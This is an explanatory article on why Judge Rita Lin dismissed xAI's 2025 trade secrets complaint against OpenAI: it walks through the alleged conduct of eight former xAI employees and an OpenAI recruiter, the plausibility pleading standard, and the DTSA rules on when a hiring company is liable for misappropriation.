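# Why Judge Lin found that xAI's trade secrets complaint alleged no misconduct by OpenAI itself

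## What was the case, and what was the judge deciding in February 2026?

On 24 February 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, dismissed a lawsuit in which xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, accused its competitor OpenAI of taking its trade secrets. xAI alleged that some of its staff copied source code and other confidential files around the time they were preparing to leave for OpenAI, but it described very little that OpenAI did. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," Lin wrote, as quoted in Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* (2026). She wrote that xAI instead offered "eight former xAI employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time," as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

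Whether an employee stole something is a separate legal question from whether the employee's next company is liable for it. Lin thought that xAI might well have a valid claim against "a couple of its former employees", but she noted that OpenAI was the "sole defendant" in this case. She gave xAI permission to file a corrected complaint.

### The parties and the claims

xAI makes Grok, a large language model that competes with the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. Two xAI companies brought the suit against three OpenAI companies, which Lin treated as a single defendant. Musk has a separate quarrel with OpenAI, before a different judge, over whether its founder Sam Altman raised donations by pretending that the organisation would stay a nonprofit. That dispute had no part in Lin's ruling.

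xAI had also sued one of the eight employees on his own. He is Xuechen Li, an engineer who worked on Grok, and xAI filed that case on 28 August 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). The suit against OpenAI came four weeks later. In it, xAI accused OpenAI of picking out people who knew its source code and its methods for launching data centres quickly, and then "inducing those employees to breach their confidentiality and other obligations", in words that Claims Journal's *Musk’s xAI Accuses Rival OpenAI of Stealing Trade Secrets* (2025) quotes from the complaint. OpenAI called the allegations false. Its lawyers wrote in OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) that xAI's employees were "leaving in droves" of their own accord and that OpenAI had every right to hire them.

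By the time Lin ruled, xAI was pressing two claims. The main one was under the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA), a 2016 federal law that lets trade secret owners sue in federal court. The other was under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. xAI had originally also accused OpenAI of intentional interference, the state-law wrong of disrupting someone else's contracts or business dealings, but it dropped that claim when it rewrote the complaint.

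A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The unpublished source code of a commercial language model would likely qualify if the company restricts who can see it and requires those people to keep it confidential. The owner doesn't need to register a trade secret, and the protection lasts as long as the secrecy does. That protection is weaker than a patent's, because a competitor may use the same method if it works it out independently. Much internal company information is sensitive without being a trade secret, a distinction that Lin would draw against xAI more than once.

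To win under the DTSA, a company must show that it owned a trade secret, that it took reasonable steps to protect it, and that the defendant misappropriated it. Misappropriation means acquiring, disclosing or using a secret in a way the statute forbids. The February ruling depended on who had allegedly committed the misappropriation.

### From the complaint to the ruling

xAI sued on 24 September 2025. OpenAI answered eight days later, on 2 October, with a motion to dismiss, which is a defendant's request to end a case because the complaint, even if its facts are true, states no valid claim. OpenAI wanted the case dismissed with prejudice, meaning for good.

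Lin never ruled on that motion. About two weeks after OpenAI filed it, xAI replaced its complaint with a longer one, the First Amended Complaint. A new complaint takes the place of the old one, so a motion that attacks the old one has nothing left to attack. Lawyers call such a motion moot, and the court confirmed on 28 October that this one was, as Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI* recounts. OpenAI then moved to dismiss the First Amended Complaint, and this was the motion Lin decided in February. (The numbering invites confusion. The First Amended Complaint was xAI's second attempt at a complaint, and the Second Amended Complaint of March 2026 was its third.)

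On 30 January 2026, Lin told both sides that she was inclined to grant OpenAI's motion in full, with permission for xAI to try again. In the four-page *Notice of Questions for Hearing* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she went through xAI's theories and explained why each seemed to her to fail. These views were tentative and did not decide the motion. Judges share such views before a hearing so that the lawyers can spend it on the points that trouble the judge. Lin barred both sides from filing written replies to the notice.

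At the hearing on 3 February, xAI's lawyers urged Judge Lin to change her mind and to consider their allegations together instead of one at a time, according to the case history in Law360's *X.AI Corp. et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al*. Her 15-page order of 24 February reached the result that the January notice had indicated.

Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026) wrongly gives 3 February, the day of the hearing, as the date xAI sued. The September filing date appears in the case data accompanying Law360's *Judge Skeptical Of XAI's Claims In OpenAI Trade Secrets Suit* (2026), and OpenAI's law firm, Munger, Tolles & Olson (2025), gave the same date when it announced the first motion to dismiss.

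Lin dismissed the complaint with leave to amend, which meant xAI could file a corrected version. It had three weeks, until 17 March. The trade secret lawyer Tishler (2026) explains in *XAI V. OpenAI* that xAI could fix the defects Lin had identified but could not add new claims or parties without asking her again. So it could not simply respond to the ruling by adding Li as a defendant. xAI filed a new complaint, which Lin dismissed permanently on 15 June 2026.

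### What a judge asks on a motion to dismiss

A motion to dismiss comes before any witness has testified and usually before either side has seen the other's files. The judge assumes the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides whether they would make the defendant legally liable.

The Supreme Court set the modern test, known as the plausibility standard, in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) and *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009). A complaint must contain facts that make the defendant's liability plausible, not merely possible. In its first motion, OpenAI quoted *Iqbal*, which requires facts that let a court infer "more than the mere possibility of misconduct". A plaintiff does not have to show at this stage that its story is more likely than not.

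The judge begins by separating factual allegations from conclusions. "Li copied the source code to a personal account" is a factual allegation, whether or not it is true. xAI also wrote in its original complaint that OpenAI "acquired" its secrets "through improper means". That is a conclusion, because xAI was repeating the words of the legal test without saying what anyone at OpenAI did. OpenAI argued that the judge should give such a sentence no weight, and the law clearly supports that argument, because otherwise anyone could get past a motion to dismiss by copying out the statute.

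The judge then assumes that the facts are true, even if the defendant denies them. This helped xAI, which had alleged, for example, that Li disclosed its secrets to OpenAI in a presentation during his job interviews. OpenAI's lawyers responded that discovery would "show unequivocally that this presentation did not happen." But in the court's January notice, Lin assumed that Li had made the presentation and asked whether xAI had alleged any facts from which one could infer that OpenAI knew it was hearing an xAI trade secret.

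xAI got into trouble on the remaining question, which was what the judge could infer from the facts alleged. A judge has to draw reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour, but an innocent explanation that fits the same facts equally well can defeat an inference of wrongdoing. In *Twombly*, for example, telephone customers accused the big regional carriers of agreeing not to compete in one another's territories, and their main evidence was that the carriers had all stayed in their own territories. The Supreme Court answered that each carrier might have chosen to do that for its own reasons, so their parallel behaviour was consistent with a conspiracy but also to be expected without one.

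Lin later spelled out the same rule in this case, in the June 2026 *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend* from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. She relied on a 2013 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind her. Under this rule, if there are two possible explanations and only one makes the defendant liable, the plaintiff needs facts that tend to rule out the innocent explanation, not just facts that fit both.

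This bears on the eight people who left xAI for OpenAI in a single summer. Their departures might have looked the same whether OpenAI had organised a theft or was hiring quickly in a field with few experts and some recruits took files without telling anyone. Lin reasoned similarly about a smaller point in January. A finance executive had reacted with hostility when xAI asked him for a certification as he left, and xAI wanted Lin to infer that he went on to use its secrets at OpenAI. She observed that people may have many reasons to be hostile to an employer they are leaving.

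### "Information and belief", and the problem of discovery

A plaintiff often cannot know what happened inside the company it is suing, so it may make an allegation "on information and belief", meaning that it believes the allegation but does not know it firsthand.

xAI used the label for a link. It alleged that a recruiter at OpenAI messaged Li about the link over Signal, an encrypted messaging application, and that the link led, "on information and belief", to a cloud storage location. The next day, xAI alleged, Li uploaded its source code to a personal cloud account. A reader who takes those sentences together may well picture Li sending the code to OpenAI. OpenAI pointed out that xAI had not actually alleged this: the account was Li's own, and nowhere did xAI claim that he put the code in the place the link led to. According to OpenAI, the link opened a folder of human resources paperwork.

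The label was proper, but Lin could accept xAI's belief about the link and still question what it implied. In January she listed the recruiter's use of Signal and cloud-based storage among the facts about Li's recruitment, and found that those facts did not support an inference that OpenAI had encouraged him to steal anything.

At the hearing, xAI's lawyers objected that they could not be expected to have evidence of OpenAI's encouragement before discovery, the stage after a complaint survives dismissal, when each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. Daily Journal reports that Lin rejected the argument even when reading the facts in xAI's favour. A plaintiff must state a plausible claim before it gets discovery, so it cannot rely on discovery to supply what the claim lacks. Lin took the same position in March, when xAI asked her to pause the case for six months while it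 looked for more facts. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she told xAI it should have investigated before it sued.

The rule is hard on a plaintiff whose best evidence, if it exists, is on the defendant's servers. Tishler thinks this difficulty is worse in AI cases than in older kinds of trade secret cases. When a competitor suddenly starts calling your customers, you can guess that it has your customer list, but an outsider can hardly tell whether stolen code was used to train a language model. Courts have so far declined to relax the rule because of this difficulty, and there is a serious reason to keep it. Discovery is expensive, and between direct competitors it means that one company's lawyers can search the other's confidential files. If a cluster of departures and a suspicion were enough to start discovery, a company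 could use a lawsuit to punish a competitor for hiring its staff, which is what OpenAI accused xAI of doing.

### What the ruling left undecided

Lin did not decide whether anyone stole anything. To rule on the motion, she had to treat xAI's allegations as true, so some of her sentences can read like findings out of context. For instance, she wrote that Li and Jimmy Fraiture, another engineer who accepted a job at OpenAI, "transferred xAI's source code onto their personal devices". That is xAI's allegation, and neither man had a chance to contest it in this case.

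Lin was judging xAI's complaint and had heard no evidence about what happened, so she did not find OpenAI innocent. Her ruling would have been the same whether someone at OpenAI had encouraged a theft and xAI had no facts to show it, or nobody at OpenAI knew about the files. Courthouse News Service paraphrased her as concluding that xAI "had sued the wrong party", which goes a little too far. She gave xAI three weeks to write a better complaint against OpenAI, which would have been pointless if OpenAI could never have been the right defendant.

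xAI lost because it failed to allege that OpenAI stole its trade secrets, as the headline of Miller (2026), *Musk's xAI failed to allege OpenAI stole trade secrets, US judge says*, accurately reports. Nobody had asked xAI for evidence yet. A plaintiff has to produce proof at trial, or when the other side seeks judgment shortly before one, and this case never got that far. Daily Journal therefore came close to a mistake when it reported that xAI "couldn't provide evidence that OpenAI misused its company secrets".

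## What did xAI allege that the eight employees and OpenAI's recruiter did?

xAI accused two of the eight, the engineers Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture, of copying its source code around the time they were leaving. It had much less to say about the other six, and two of those it accused of nothing except changing jobs. As for OpenAI, xAI alleged that one recruiter was in contact with both engineers over Signal, that she sent Li a link and an enthusiastic message, and that OpenAI offered both men a lot of money. It also alleged that Li disclosed its secrets to OpenAI in a job interview.

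### Who the eight were

In its original complaint of September 2025, xAI described a "hiring spree" that took at least eight of its employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2025). The complaint focused on Li, Fraiture and a senior finance executive, Courthouse News Service reported at the time. It also named five others, but OpenAI objected that xAI accused them only of taking a job at OpenAI, and asked Lin to strike the paragraphs about them. The First Amended Complaint covered the same eight people but added allegations against three of those five.

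Only seven of the eight worked at OpenAI, because Li never started. In its answer, which admits or denies each numbered paragraph of the original complaint, OpenAI (2025) confirmed that it had hired the other seven.

Lin went through all eight in the January notice from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. With dates and details from the other filings and from reports of her February order, the allegations look like this:

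| Who | What xAI alleged | When | Contact with OpenAI | Worked at OpenAI? | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xuechen Li, engineer | Uploaded the source code to a personal cloud account; presented xAI secrets in an interview | Presentation 13 July 2025, upload 25 July | Recruiter, Signal messages, a link, a job offer | No, OpenAI withdrew the offer | Facts showing that OpenAI got the code, or knew the presentation contained secrets |
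| Jimmy Fraiture, engineer | Copied source code to a personal device by AirDrop; took a recording of Musk | 31 July 2025 (source code) | Same recruiter, Signal messages, an office visit, a job offer | Yes, from 2 September 2025 | Any use of the files in the new job |
| Senior finance executive | Knew xAI's data centre secrets; refused to sign a termination certificate | On and after leaving | xAI alleged a "corrupt bargain"; OpenAI says they first spoke weeks after he left | Yes, in a data centre role | Any use of the secrets in the new job |
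| Two employees | Kept xAI work chats and later shared information from them with an unnamed third party | After leaving | Their hiring | Yes | Facts showing that the chats held trade secrets, or that the sharing was part of their work for OpenAI |
| One employee | Tried to open an internal xAI document | After starting at OpenAI | The hiring | Yes | Access, because the attempt failed |
| Two employees | Left xAI for OpenAI | Summer 2025 | Their hiring | Yes | Any specific act |

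### Li and the source code

According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025) in its separate suit against Li, he joined the company in February 2024 as one of its first twenty or so engineers, and his work on Grok gave him access to every part of its technology. xAI alleged that on 25 July 2025 he renamed and compressed confidential files, copied them from his work laptop to storage he controlled, and deleted his browser history and system logs to hide the copying. He had recently sold about $7 million of his xAI shares and received the last of the money that day. He resigned three days later.

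On his last day, 1 August, Li signed a termination certificate, a form on which departing xAI employees certify that they have searched for and returned all company documents. They also agree to delete any confidential information left on their own devices and to give xAI access to confirm this. If xAI's account of 25 July is right, Li signed the form a week after taking the files.

xAI called the theft "beyond dispute", because it said Li had admitted it in a handwritten document and again in meetings, with his lawyer present. No other allegation in the case about an employee is as strong, but it is still xAI's description of what he admitted. Li also has good reason to say little now. According to Belanger (2026), in *Musk has no proof OpenAI stole xAI trade secrets, judge rules*, the FBI is investigating xAI's accusations, so anything he hands over in the civil suit could help a criminal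 case against him.

In the suit against OpenAI, xAI alleged that Li uploaded "the entire xAI source code base to a personal cloud account", according to Lin's February order, as quoted by Belanger. Lin noted that Li had connected this account to ChatGPT. Such a connection lets the chatbot read the files in the account, but it does not show that anyone at OpenAI asked for the code or looked at it. Lin found no concrete allegation that OpenAI had acquired the code.

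A summary of the First Amended Complaint by the law firm Beck Reed Riden gives a much more damaging version, in which xAI accused Li of opening his personal accounts from OpenAI's network and accused OpenAI of finding out while it was onboarding him. This is very hard to reconcile with the rest of the record. Lin wrote in January that Li never worked at OpenAI, and Tishler, who wrote the firm's summary, agreed in March 2026 that he "never actually started working" there. The summary may have garbled the allegation about the ChatGPT connection, but its version isn't safe to rely on either way.

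### The interview presentation

xAI alleged only one instance of a secret reaching OpenAI, the presentation. It made this allegation on information and belief, and dated the presentation to 13 July, twelve days before the alleged upload.

According to OpenAI's account of the original complaint, xAI alleged that OpenAI was "unsatisfied" with what Li presented, "strung Li along" for more than a week, and offered him a job only after he had taken the source code. OpenAI's lawyers called this contradictory, which isn't quite right, since a company could receive one secret and want a better one. But xAI didn't describe what the presentation contained or say who at OpenAI saw it, and one passage of the complaint referred only to confidential information, not to trade secrets.

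In its answer, OpenAI denied that Li gave it any interview presentation on 13 July, and Judge Lin never had to decide who was right.

The two companies' dates for the job offer also differ. xAI alleged that Li had accepted a job at OpenAI, starting on 19 August, before he resigned on 28 July. OpenAI says it sent the offer on 28 July and that he accepted by 1 August. By OpenAI's dates, the offer came three days after the alleged copying, but its lawyers wrote in the October motion that xAI had accused Li of downloading the code after accepting. OpenAI revoked the offer after Judge Lin temporarily barred Li from working there.

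### Fraiture and the AirDrop

Fraiture, however, did go to work at OpenAI. OpenAI confirmed most of the dates of his recruitment. The recruiter sent him a calendar invitation as early as 17 July. He arranged to visit OpenAI on 24 July and signed a non-disclosure agreement as part of the interview process. OpenAI sent him an offer on 29 July, and he accepted it by the next day.

xAI alleged that on 31 July Fraiture used AirDrop, Apple's tool for sending files wirelessly between nearby devices, to move source code from his work laptop to a personal device. It also accused him of taking a recording of a company meeting in which, Courthouse News Service reported, Musk discussed future plans, the product roadmap and commercial contracts. xAI said Fraiture was not forthcoming when it asked him what he had downloaded.

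In its original complaint, xAI alleged that Fraiture kept the code "for at least a few weeks" and then, on information and belief, deleted it while on garden leave (still on the payroll but no longer working). He started at OpenAI on 2 September. xAI's allegation helped OpenAI, which concluded that he could not have used the code there if he no longer had it. Belanger reports that Fraiture says he deleted the files before starting. No court has tested whether he did, or whether he kept another copy.

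Belanger also writes that two employees, evidently Li and Fraiture, "admitted to stealing confidential information". Her article describes a ruling that took xAI's allegations as true, so it doesn't establish that either man made such an admission.

Even if Fraiture did delete everything, he might have remembered something he could use in a similar job. But xAI seems to have said little about what he did at OpenAI. Lin wrote in her February order that he was "presumably in a role similar to his position at xAI" (quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). She probably would not have needed to presume this if the complaint had described his job. That is another reason to doubt the Beck Reed Riden summary, which says xAI alleged that he joined a team working on similar deployment technology.

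### The finance executive

xAI did not name this executive. He worked there for three months, according to OpenAI, and later took a job at OpenAI that dealt with data centres. xAI considered its speed at launching data centres a large advantage over its competitors, and alleged that he had learned everything he knew about AI data centres while working there. It found it suspicious that he then accepted what it called a "lesser role" at OpenAI.

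In its original complaint, xAI emphasised the phrase "secret sauce", which it used to describe its data centre operations, and attributed this view to the executive. OpenAI pointed out that in the words xAI quoted, he had used the phrase for the data centre *team*. A company can't claim its staff as a trade secret, so OpenAI read the quotation as showing only that he thought his colleagues were good.

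He refused to sign the termination certificate. When xAI contacted him about its confidentiality concerns, he replied with an obscenity and told the company to leave him alone. According to xAI, every employee agrees when hired to sign a termination statement if the company requires one, so his refusal may well have broken that promise, but it's poor evidence that he took anything.

xAI alleged that he quit as part of a "corrupt bargain" to use its confidential information for OpenAI's benefit. OpenAI gave a completely different account. It said that he had no contact with OpenAI while he worked at xAI and first connected with it several weeks after he left. OpenAI said he resigned because he would not take part in or tolerate unlawful activity that he saw at xAI, and because xAI never gave him the information or the control over its finances that his job required. It added that he had made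 the accusation of unlawful activity in a demand for arbitration, a private alternative to suing in court. That accusation is as untested as xAI's accusations against him. If OpenAI's dates are right, however, there was nobody at OpenAI for him to have bargained with when he quit.

### The other five

Two employees kept xAI work chats on their personal devices after they left and admitted it, according to Courthouse News Service. They later shared information from the chats with someone xAI did not identify. In the court's January notice, Lin saw no basis for inferring that this information included trade secrets. Work chats at an AI company could contain valuable technical details, but they could just as easily be about meetings and lunch, so xAI needed to allege which kind these were.

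In October 2025, before xAI added the allegation about the chats, OpenAI offered a partial explanation for how xAI material might end up on a former employee's phone. It wrote that xAI has its staff use personal messaging apps on their own devices for work, and that in some cases xAI kept sending information to those devices after people had left the company and tried to leave the channels. If that is true, the two may have kept the chats without doing anything deliberate, though that wouldn't explain why they shared what was in them.

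xAI alleged that another employee tried to open an internal xAI document when he was already working at OpenAI. Courthouse News Service describes the document's subject as data centre optimisation, and Dataconomy, a technology news site, also mentions hiring. This is the only allegation that someone sought xAI's information while employed by OpenAI. But he couldn't open the document, so he got nothing from it that he could have passed on.

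The remaining two "simply left xAI for OpenAI", as Lin put it in the February order.

### The recruiter

OpenAI admitted that the recruiter was in contact with both Li and Fraiture in July 2025, and said she was doing her job. It also admitted that she and Fraiture sometimes discussed his recruitment over Signal. xAI alleged that she sent Li a Signal message on 24 July. OpenAI answered that it lacked the knowledge to confirm this, but it explained in detail what the link was.

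According to OpenAI, the link opened a recruiting folder with documents about benefits and pay. Li looked at it the same day, and a few days later the recruiter sent him an updated link with his offer. OpenAI said he had no permission to upload or download files, so he could not have used the folder to deliver source code. OpenAI included screenshots of the recruiter's emails in its answer. *OpenAI Fires Back* (Tishler, 2025) describes them as showing a link to a benefits packet on DocSend, a document-sharing service. OpenAI added that xAI had access to Li's email and therefore knew all this when it sued.

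This is OpenAI's most convincing denial, because it comes with documents and xAI was in a position to contradict it. The documents can't show what else the recruiter and Li may have said to each other.

xAI's other exhibit was a message of two letters. The recruiter wrote "nw!" to Li four hours after he had downloaded the source code, and xAI read it as "no way!", the reaction of someone hearing exciting news. OpenAI says it means "no worries", which is a common use of the abbreviation. As the court's January notice points out, the complaint did not include whatever Li had said to prompt it. OpenAI says that the recruiter knew nothing about any download. Lin considered the message on xAI's reading too, and it still wasn't enough.

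### The pay and the timing

xAI alleged that OpenAI offered Li and Fraiture "substantial compensation", and that this was partly a reward for stealing. OpenAI replied that AI researchers are expensive everywhere. xAI had itself offered both men millions of dollars in cash and shares, and had written in its complaint that companies in this field spend "immense" sums on top researchers. To turn the offers into evidence of a payment for secrets, OpenAI argued, xAI would have had to allege that the men received more than they were worth without any stolen code. It did not allege that.

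Two engineers, Li and Fraiture, allegedly copied source code within a week of each other, while the same recruiter was arranging for them to join OpenAI. Li allegedly copied the code before OpenAI sent him an offer, which at least fits xAI's theory that OpenAI was waiting for the code before making one. Fraiture had already accepted his offer when he allegedly copied his files, so xAI would have needed to show some earlier promise or request, and it offered no facts about one.

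xAI also claimed that OpenAI chose whom to hire based on their access to xAI's secrets. OpenAI denied this and said that it values experience in AI, as every company in the field does. It noted that xAI's own founders came from companies like Google, Microsoft and OpenAI itself. It also pointed to several senior people who had recently left xAI without joining OpenAI, including xAI's general counsel and one of its founders.

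OpenAI says it tells recruits that it does not want other companies' confidential information, and makes them agree not to bring or use any. It also says its lawyers repeatedly asked xAI's lawyers before the lawsuit what information was supposedly missing, so that they could look for it, and got no reply. A policy like this doesn't prove that everyone at OpenAI followed it, but xAI had no message in which the recruiter or anyone else at OpenAI asked for a file. Tishler notes that xAI never alleged OpenAI had made either engineer's job conditional on handing over secrets.

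## When does trade secret law make a hiring company liable for its own acts?

A hiring company is liable for its own acts if it acquires, discloses or uses another company's trade secret when it knows, or has reason to know, that the secret reached it wrongfully. Hiring someone who has a stolen file at home isn't one of those acts. So xAI had to allege facts about how OpenAI acquired, disclosed or used xAI's secrets, and about what someone at OpenAI knew at the time.

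### The three acts

The rules are in two of the DTSA's definitions, 18 U.S.C. § 1839(5) and (6), which govinfo's *Title 18* prints in full. (Title 18 is the federal criminal code. The civil claim is there because in 2016 Congress was extending a 1996 law that made trade secret theft a crime.)

Paragraph (5) defines misappropriation in two parts, with the word "or" between them. One part is about acquiring a secret, and the other is about disclosing or using it without the owner's consent. What the company must have known, and when, depends on which act it committed and how the secret reached it:

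| What the company does | What it must know or have reason to know | When |
|---|---|---|
| Acquires the secret | That someone obtained it by improper means | On acquiring it |
| Discloses or uses a secret that it obtained by improper means itself | Nothing more | Not applicable |
| Discloses or uses a secret that came through someone else | That this person obtained it by improper means, or owed its owner a duty to keep it secret or limit its use | At the time of the disclosure or use |
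| Discloses or uses a secret learned in circumstances that created such a duty | That those were the circumstances | At the time of the disclosure or use |
| Discloses or uses a secret that someone learned by accident or mistake | That it is a trade secret, and that someone learned it that way | Before the company materially changes its position |

"Reason to know" means that a company can be liable without actually knowing. *Silvaco Data Systems v. Intel Corp* (Rushing, 2010), a California appeal decision, quotes a standard summary of American law, under which a company has reason to know if a reasonable person in its position would have inferred that it was holding someone else's secret wrongfully. Some courts go further and ask whether a reasonable person would have made enquiries and found out. So a manager who sees something suspicious can't safely decide not to ask about it.

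When a company learns of a theft matters most if it uses the secret over a long period. Suppose a company builds on a recruit's code in good faith, then receives a convincing letter from the code's owner saying the recruit stole it. The company's earlier use was innocent, but if it keeps using the code, it does so with reason to know the code was stolen.

A company could also be liable for disclosing a trade secret, for example by handing a competitor's design to a contractor, even if it made nothing from the design itself. In *Neuron Space v. Blue Cubed* (2026), a federal court in California held that a defendant had misappropriated a trade secret by giving a document to a third party without authorisation, according to Faegre Drinker's *Federal Court Addresses Trade-Secret Protection When Startups Pitch to Venture Capital Investors* (2026).

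The definitions also cover secrets that an engineer has only memorized. xAI's engineers learned its source code legitimately, under a promise of confidentiality. If one of them reproduced part of it from memory at OpenAI, he would be using a secret he had learned under a duty to protect it, even if he had never copied a file. But xAI would need facts showing that he had done this. In California, it can't simply argue that he would inevitably do so because the two jobs were alike.

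### Where inducement fits

Paragraph (6) defines "improper means" to include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage, and "breach or inducement of a breach of a duty to maintain secrecy." These are only examples, so a court can add to them. The definition excludes reverse engineering (working out how a product was made by studying it), independent derivation (arriving at the same idea without help), and any other lawful way of getting the information.

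An engineer who has promised secrecy and then hands over the code is using improper means, and so is a recruiter who persuades him to do it. Inducement is therefore one way an acquisition can become wrongful, rather than a fourth act alongside acquisition, disclosure and use. It also makes the company's knowledge easy to show, because a company that asked an engineer to break his promise can hardly deny knowing how it got the code.

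If a company talks an engineer into taking the code but he never delivers it, then on a literal reading of paragraph (5) the company hasn't acquired, disclosed or used anything. The owner would probably argue that the engineer was acting as the company's agent when he copied the code, so his acquisition was also the company's. OpenAI's October 2025 motion described an attempt at this argument in *Alert Enterprise v. Rana* (2023). The plaintiff alleged that its employee had met repeatedly with a competitor's chief executive before resigning, and that the two had conspired to steal its secrets. The court thought these allegations were too conclusory to show that the employee was the competitor's agent.

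Lin seems to have accepted that OpenAI could be liable for inducing the thefts if xAI had alleged facts to support that claim. In a part of her February order that Courthouse News Service quotes, she considered inducement separately from use, finding that xAI had given no facts to suggest that OpenAI encouraged the thefts, and none to suggest that the recruits used stolen secrets in their new jobs. Because she found no sign of encouragement, she didn't need to decide whether it would be enough if the code never reached OpenAI.

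### What the company itself has to know

A company that hires from a competitor rarely takes anything from the competitor directly. If it gets a secret at all, it gets it from the recruit. Courts call this indirect misappropriation: getting a secret from someone other than its owner while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone wrongly took or disclosed it. (Lawyers also speak of a company's "direct liability", meaning liability for its own wrongs and not its employees'. A company can be directly liable for indirect misappropriation, which is confusing but not contradictory.)

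For the test, OpenAI relied on *Navigation Holdings, LLC v. Alex Molavi, et al* (2020), an order by Judge Lucy Koh of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs were an aluminium alloy supplier, Primrose, and its subsidiary, Xi Dong. Molavi ran Xi Dong, and in 2014 he negotiated its exclusive supply agreement with Tung Shin, a Vietnamese company. According to the plaintiffs, he set up a competing company, U.S. Metal, in about September 2017, while still working for them. By March 2018 he had left for Tung Shin, and that September he created an American sales company for it. The plaintiffs accused him of taking detailed client and price information and a specialised process for treating aluminium tubes, and of using these to win business.

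Koh let the trade secret claims against Molavi go ahead. She dismissed those against everyone else (the three companies and two Tung Shin executives) but let the plaintiffs try again.

Under the test Koh applied, the plaintiffs had to allege facts showing that each of these defendants, before using or disclosing the information, knew or had reason to know both that it was a trade secret and that the person supplying it had obtained it by improper means or was breaching a duty of confidentiality. (The test, like the statute, has an alternative for secrets disclosed by mistake.) The plaintiffs alleged that the defendants "had reason to know" of the duty to keep the information secret, but this only repeated the legal test, and Koh gave it no weight.

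She contrasted their complaint with two others that alleged enough, because each described something the defendant had seen or heard that should have warned it. In *Genentech v. JHL Biotech* (2019), the defendant allegedly received a report with the plaintiff's name on it, marked "Confidential" and "Internal Only". In *Wang v. Palo Alto Networks* (2013), someone had allegedly told the defendant at a meeting that the information was the subject of a pending patent application, and such applications are usually confidential until publication.

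The plaintiffs in *Navigation Holdings* also claimed that Tung Shin knew of Molavi's duties to them and hired him intending for him to take and use their secrets. Koh answered that they never alleged that Tung Shin itself had used the secrets. They had attributed Molavi's acts to every company he was connected with, "without differentiating what each specific Defendant is alleged to have done." Lin made much the same criticism of xAI six years later.

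The law doesn't automatically attribute an employee's knowledge to his company. Someone who steals a trade secret always knows he stole it, so if his knowledge counted as his new employer's from his first day, the knowledge requirement would protect almost no company that hired such a person. The law does normally attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work for it. But an engineer who copied a file before he arrived learned where it came from in a different job, and he has every reason to hide that from his new colleagues.

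*Navigation Holdings* is a strange case to draw this lesson from, though, because Molavi was U.S. Metal's founder and chief executive, and it is hard to see who at the company could have been unaware of what he knew. Koh didn't discuss when a chief executive's knowledge counts as the company's. It's safer to read her order as a ruling on what a plaintiff has to allege about each defendant than as a general rule that companies don't know what their leaders know.

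Her test also seems a little stricter than the statute. Congress expressly required the defendant to have reason to know that the information "was a trade secret" only in the clause about accidents and mistakes. The other clauses focus on how the secret was obtained or on the duty attached to it. One could read the same requirement into them, since it is hard to know that someone stole a trade secret without knowing that it is one. But the wording Koh used came from a 2009 decision, seven years before the DTSA existed.

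OpenAI applied the test to Li's alleged interview presentation. It argued that because xAI hadn't said who saw the presentation, nothing showed that the viewer had the technical knowledge to recognise confidential material. It also cited *Carr v. AutoNation* (2018), in which the court dismissed a claim because the plaintiff hadn't explained what specifically should have alerted the defendant that another company's possession of a business plan was wrongful. These are strong arguments against a complaint with so little detail.

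OpenAI went too far, however, when it added that there was "no reason to think" a company would know that a job candidate was disclosing something without permission. Companies that build language models know that their competitors' engineers owe duties of secrecy. Any competent interviewer would have reason to know that something was wrong if a candidate showed slides of a competitor's unreleased source code, but might not if the candidate only described his past work in general terms. Lin couldn't tell from xAI's complaint which of these situations it was alleging.

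### Possession is not acquisition

Lin wrote in February that "Mere possession of trade secrets is not sufficient to constitute misappropriation," as quoted by Courthouse News Service. Acquiring a secret can be illegal on its own, but a company can possess a stolen file without having done anything to get it, or without having had any reason for suspicion when it received the file.

Lawyers usually cite *Silvaco*, a California appeal decision, on this question. Silvaco sold SmartSpice, a program for simulating electronic circuits. In December 2000 it sued a competitor, Circuit Semantics, alleging that two former Silvaco employees had helped put its secrets into a competing program, DynaSpice. Silvaco obtained a judgment against Circuit Semantics and then sued several of that company's customers, including Intel, which had bought and used DynaSpice.

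Silvaco's secrets were in its source code. Programmers write source code, and anyone with the right training can read it to see how the program works. A computer then translates it into executable code, long strings of numbers that a machine can run but people can't readily understand. Intel had only ever had the executable version of DynaSpice, so the trial court ruled for Intel without a trial, and the appeal court agreed.

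Rushing, who wrote the opinion, compared Silvaco's argument to accusing a customer in a pie shop of stealing a recipe. The baker uses the recipe, but eating the pie doesn't count as using it, even if the customer has heard that the baker stole it from a competitor. Rushing also pointed out that if running a program counted as using its source code, everyone who bought software could be sued over thefts long before they bought it.

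Rushing wrote that "acquisition" "implies pointed conduct intended to secure dominion over the thing". He added that someone who passively receives a secret, and neither discloses nor uses it, has not misappropriated it. This would protect a company whose new engineer emails it an unwanted stolen file.

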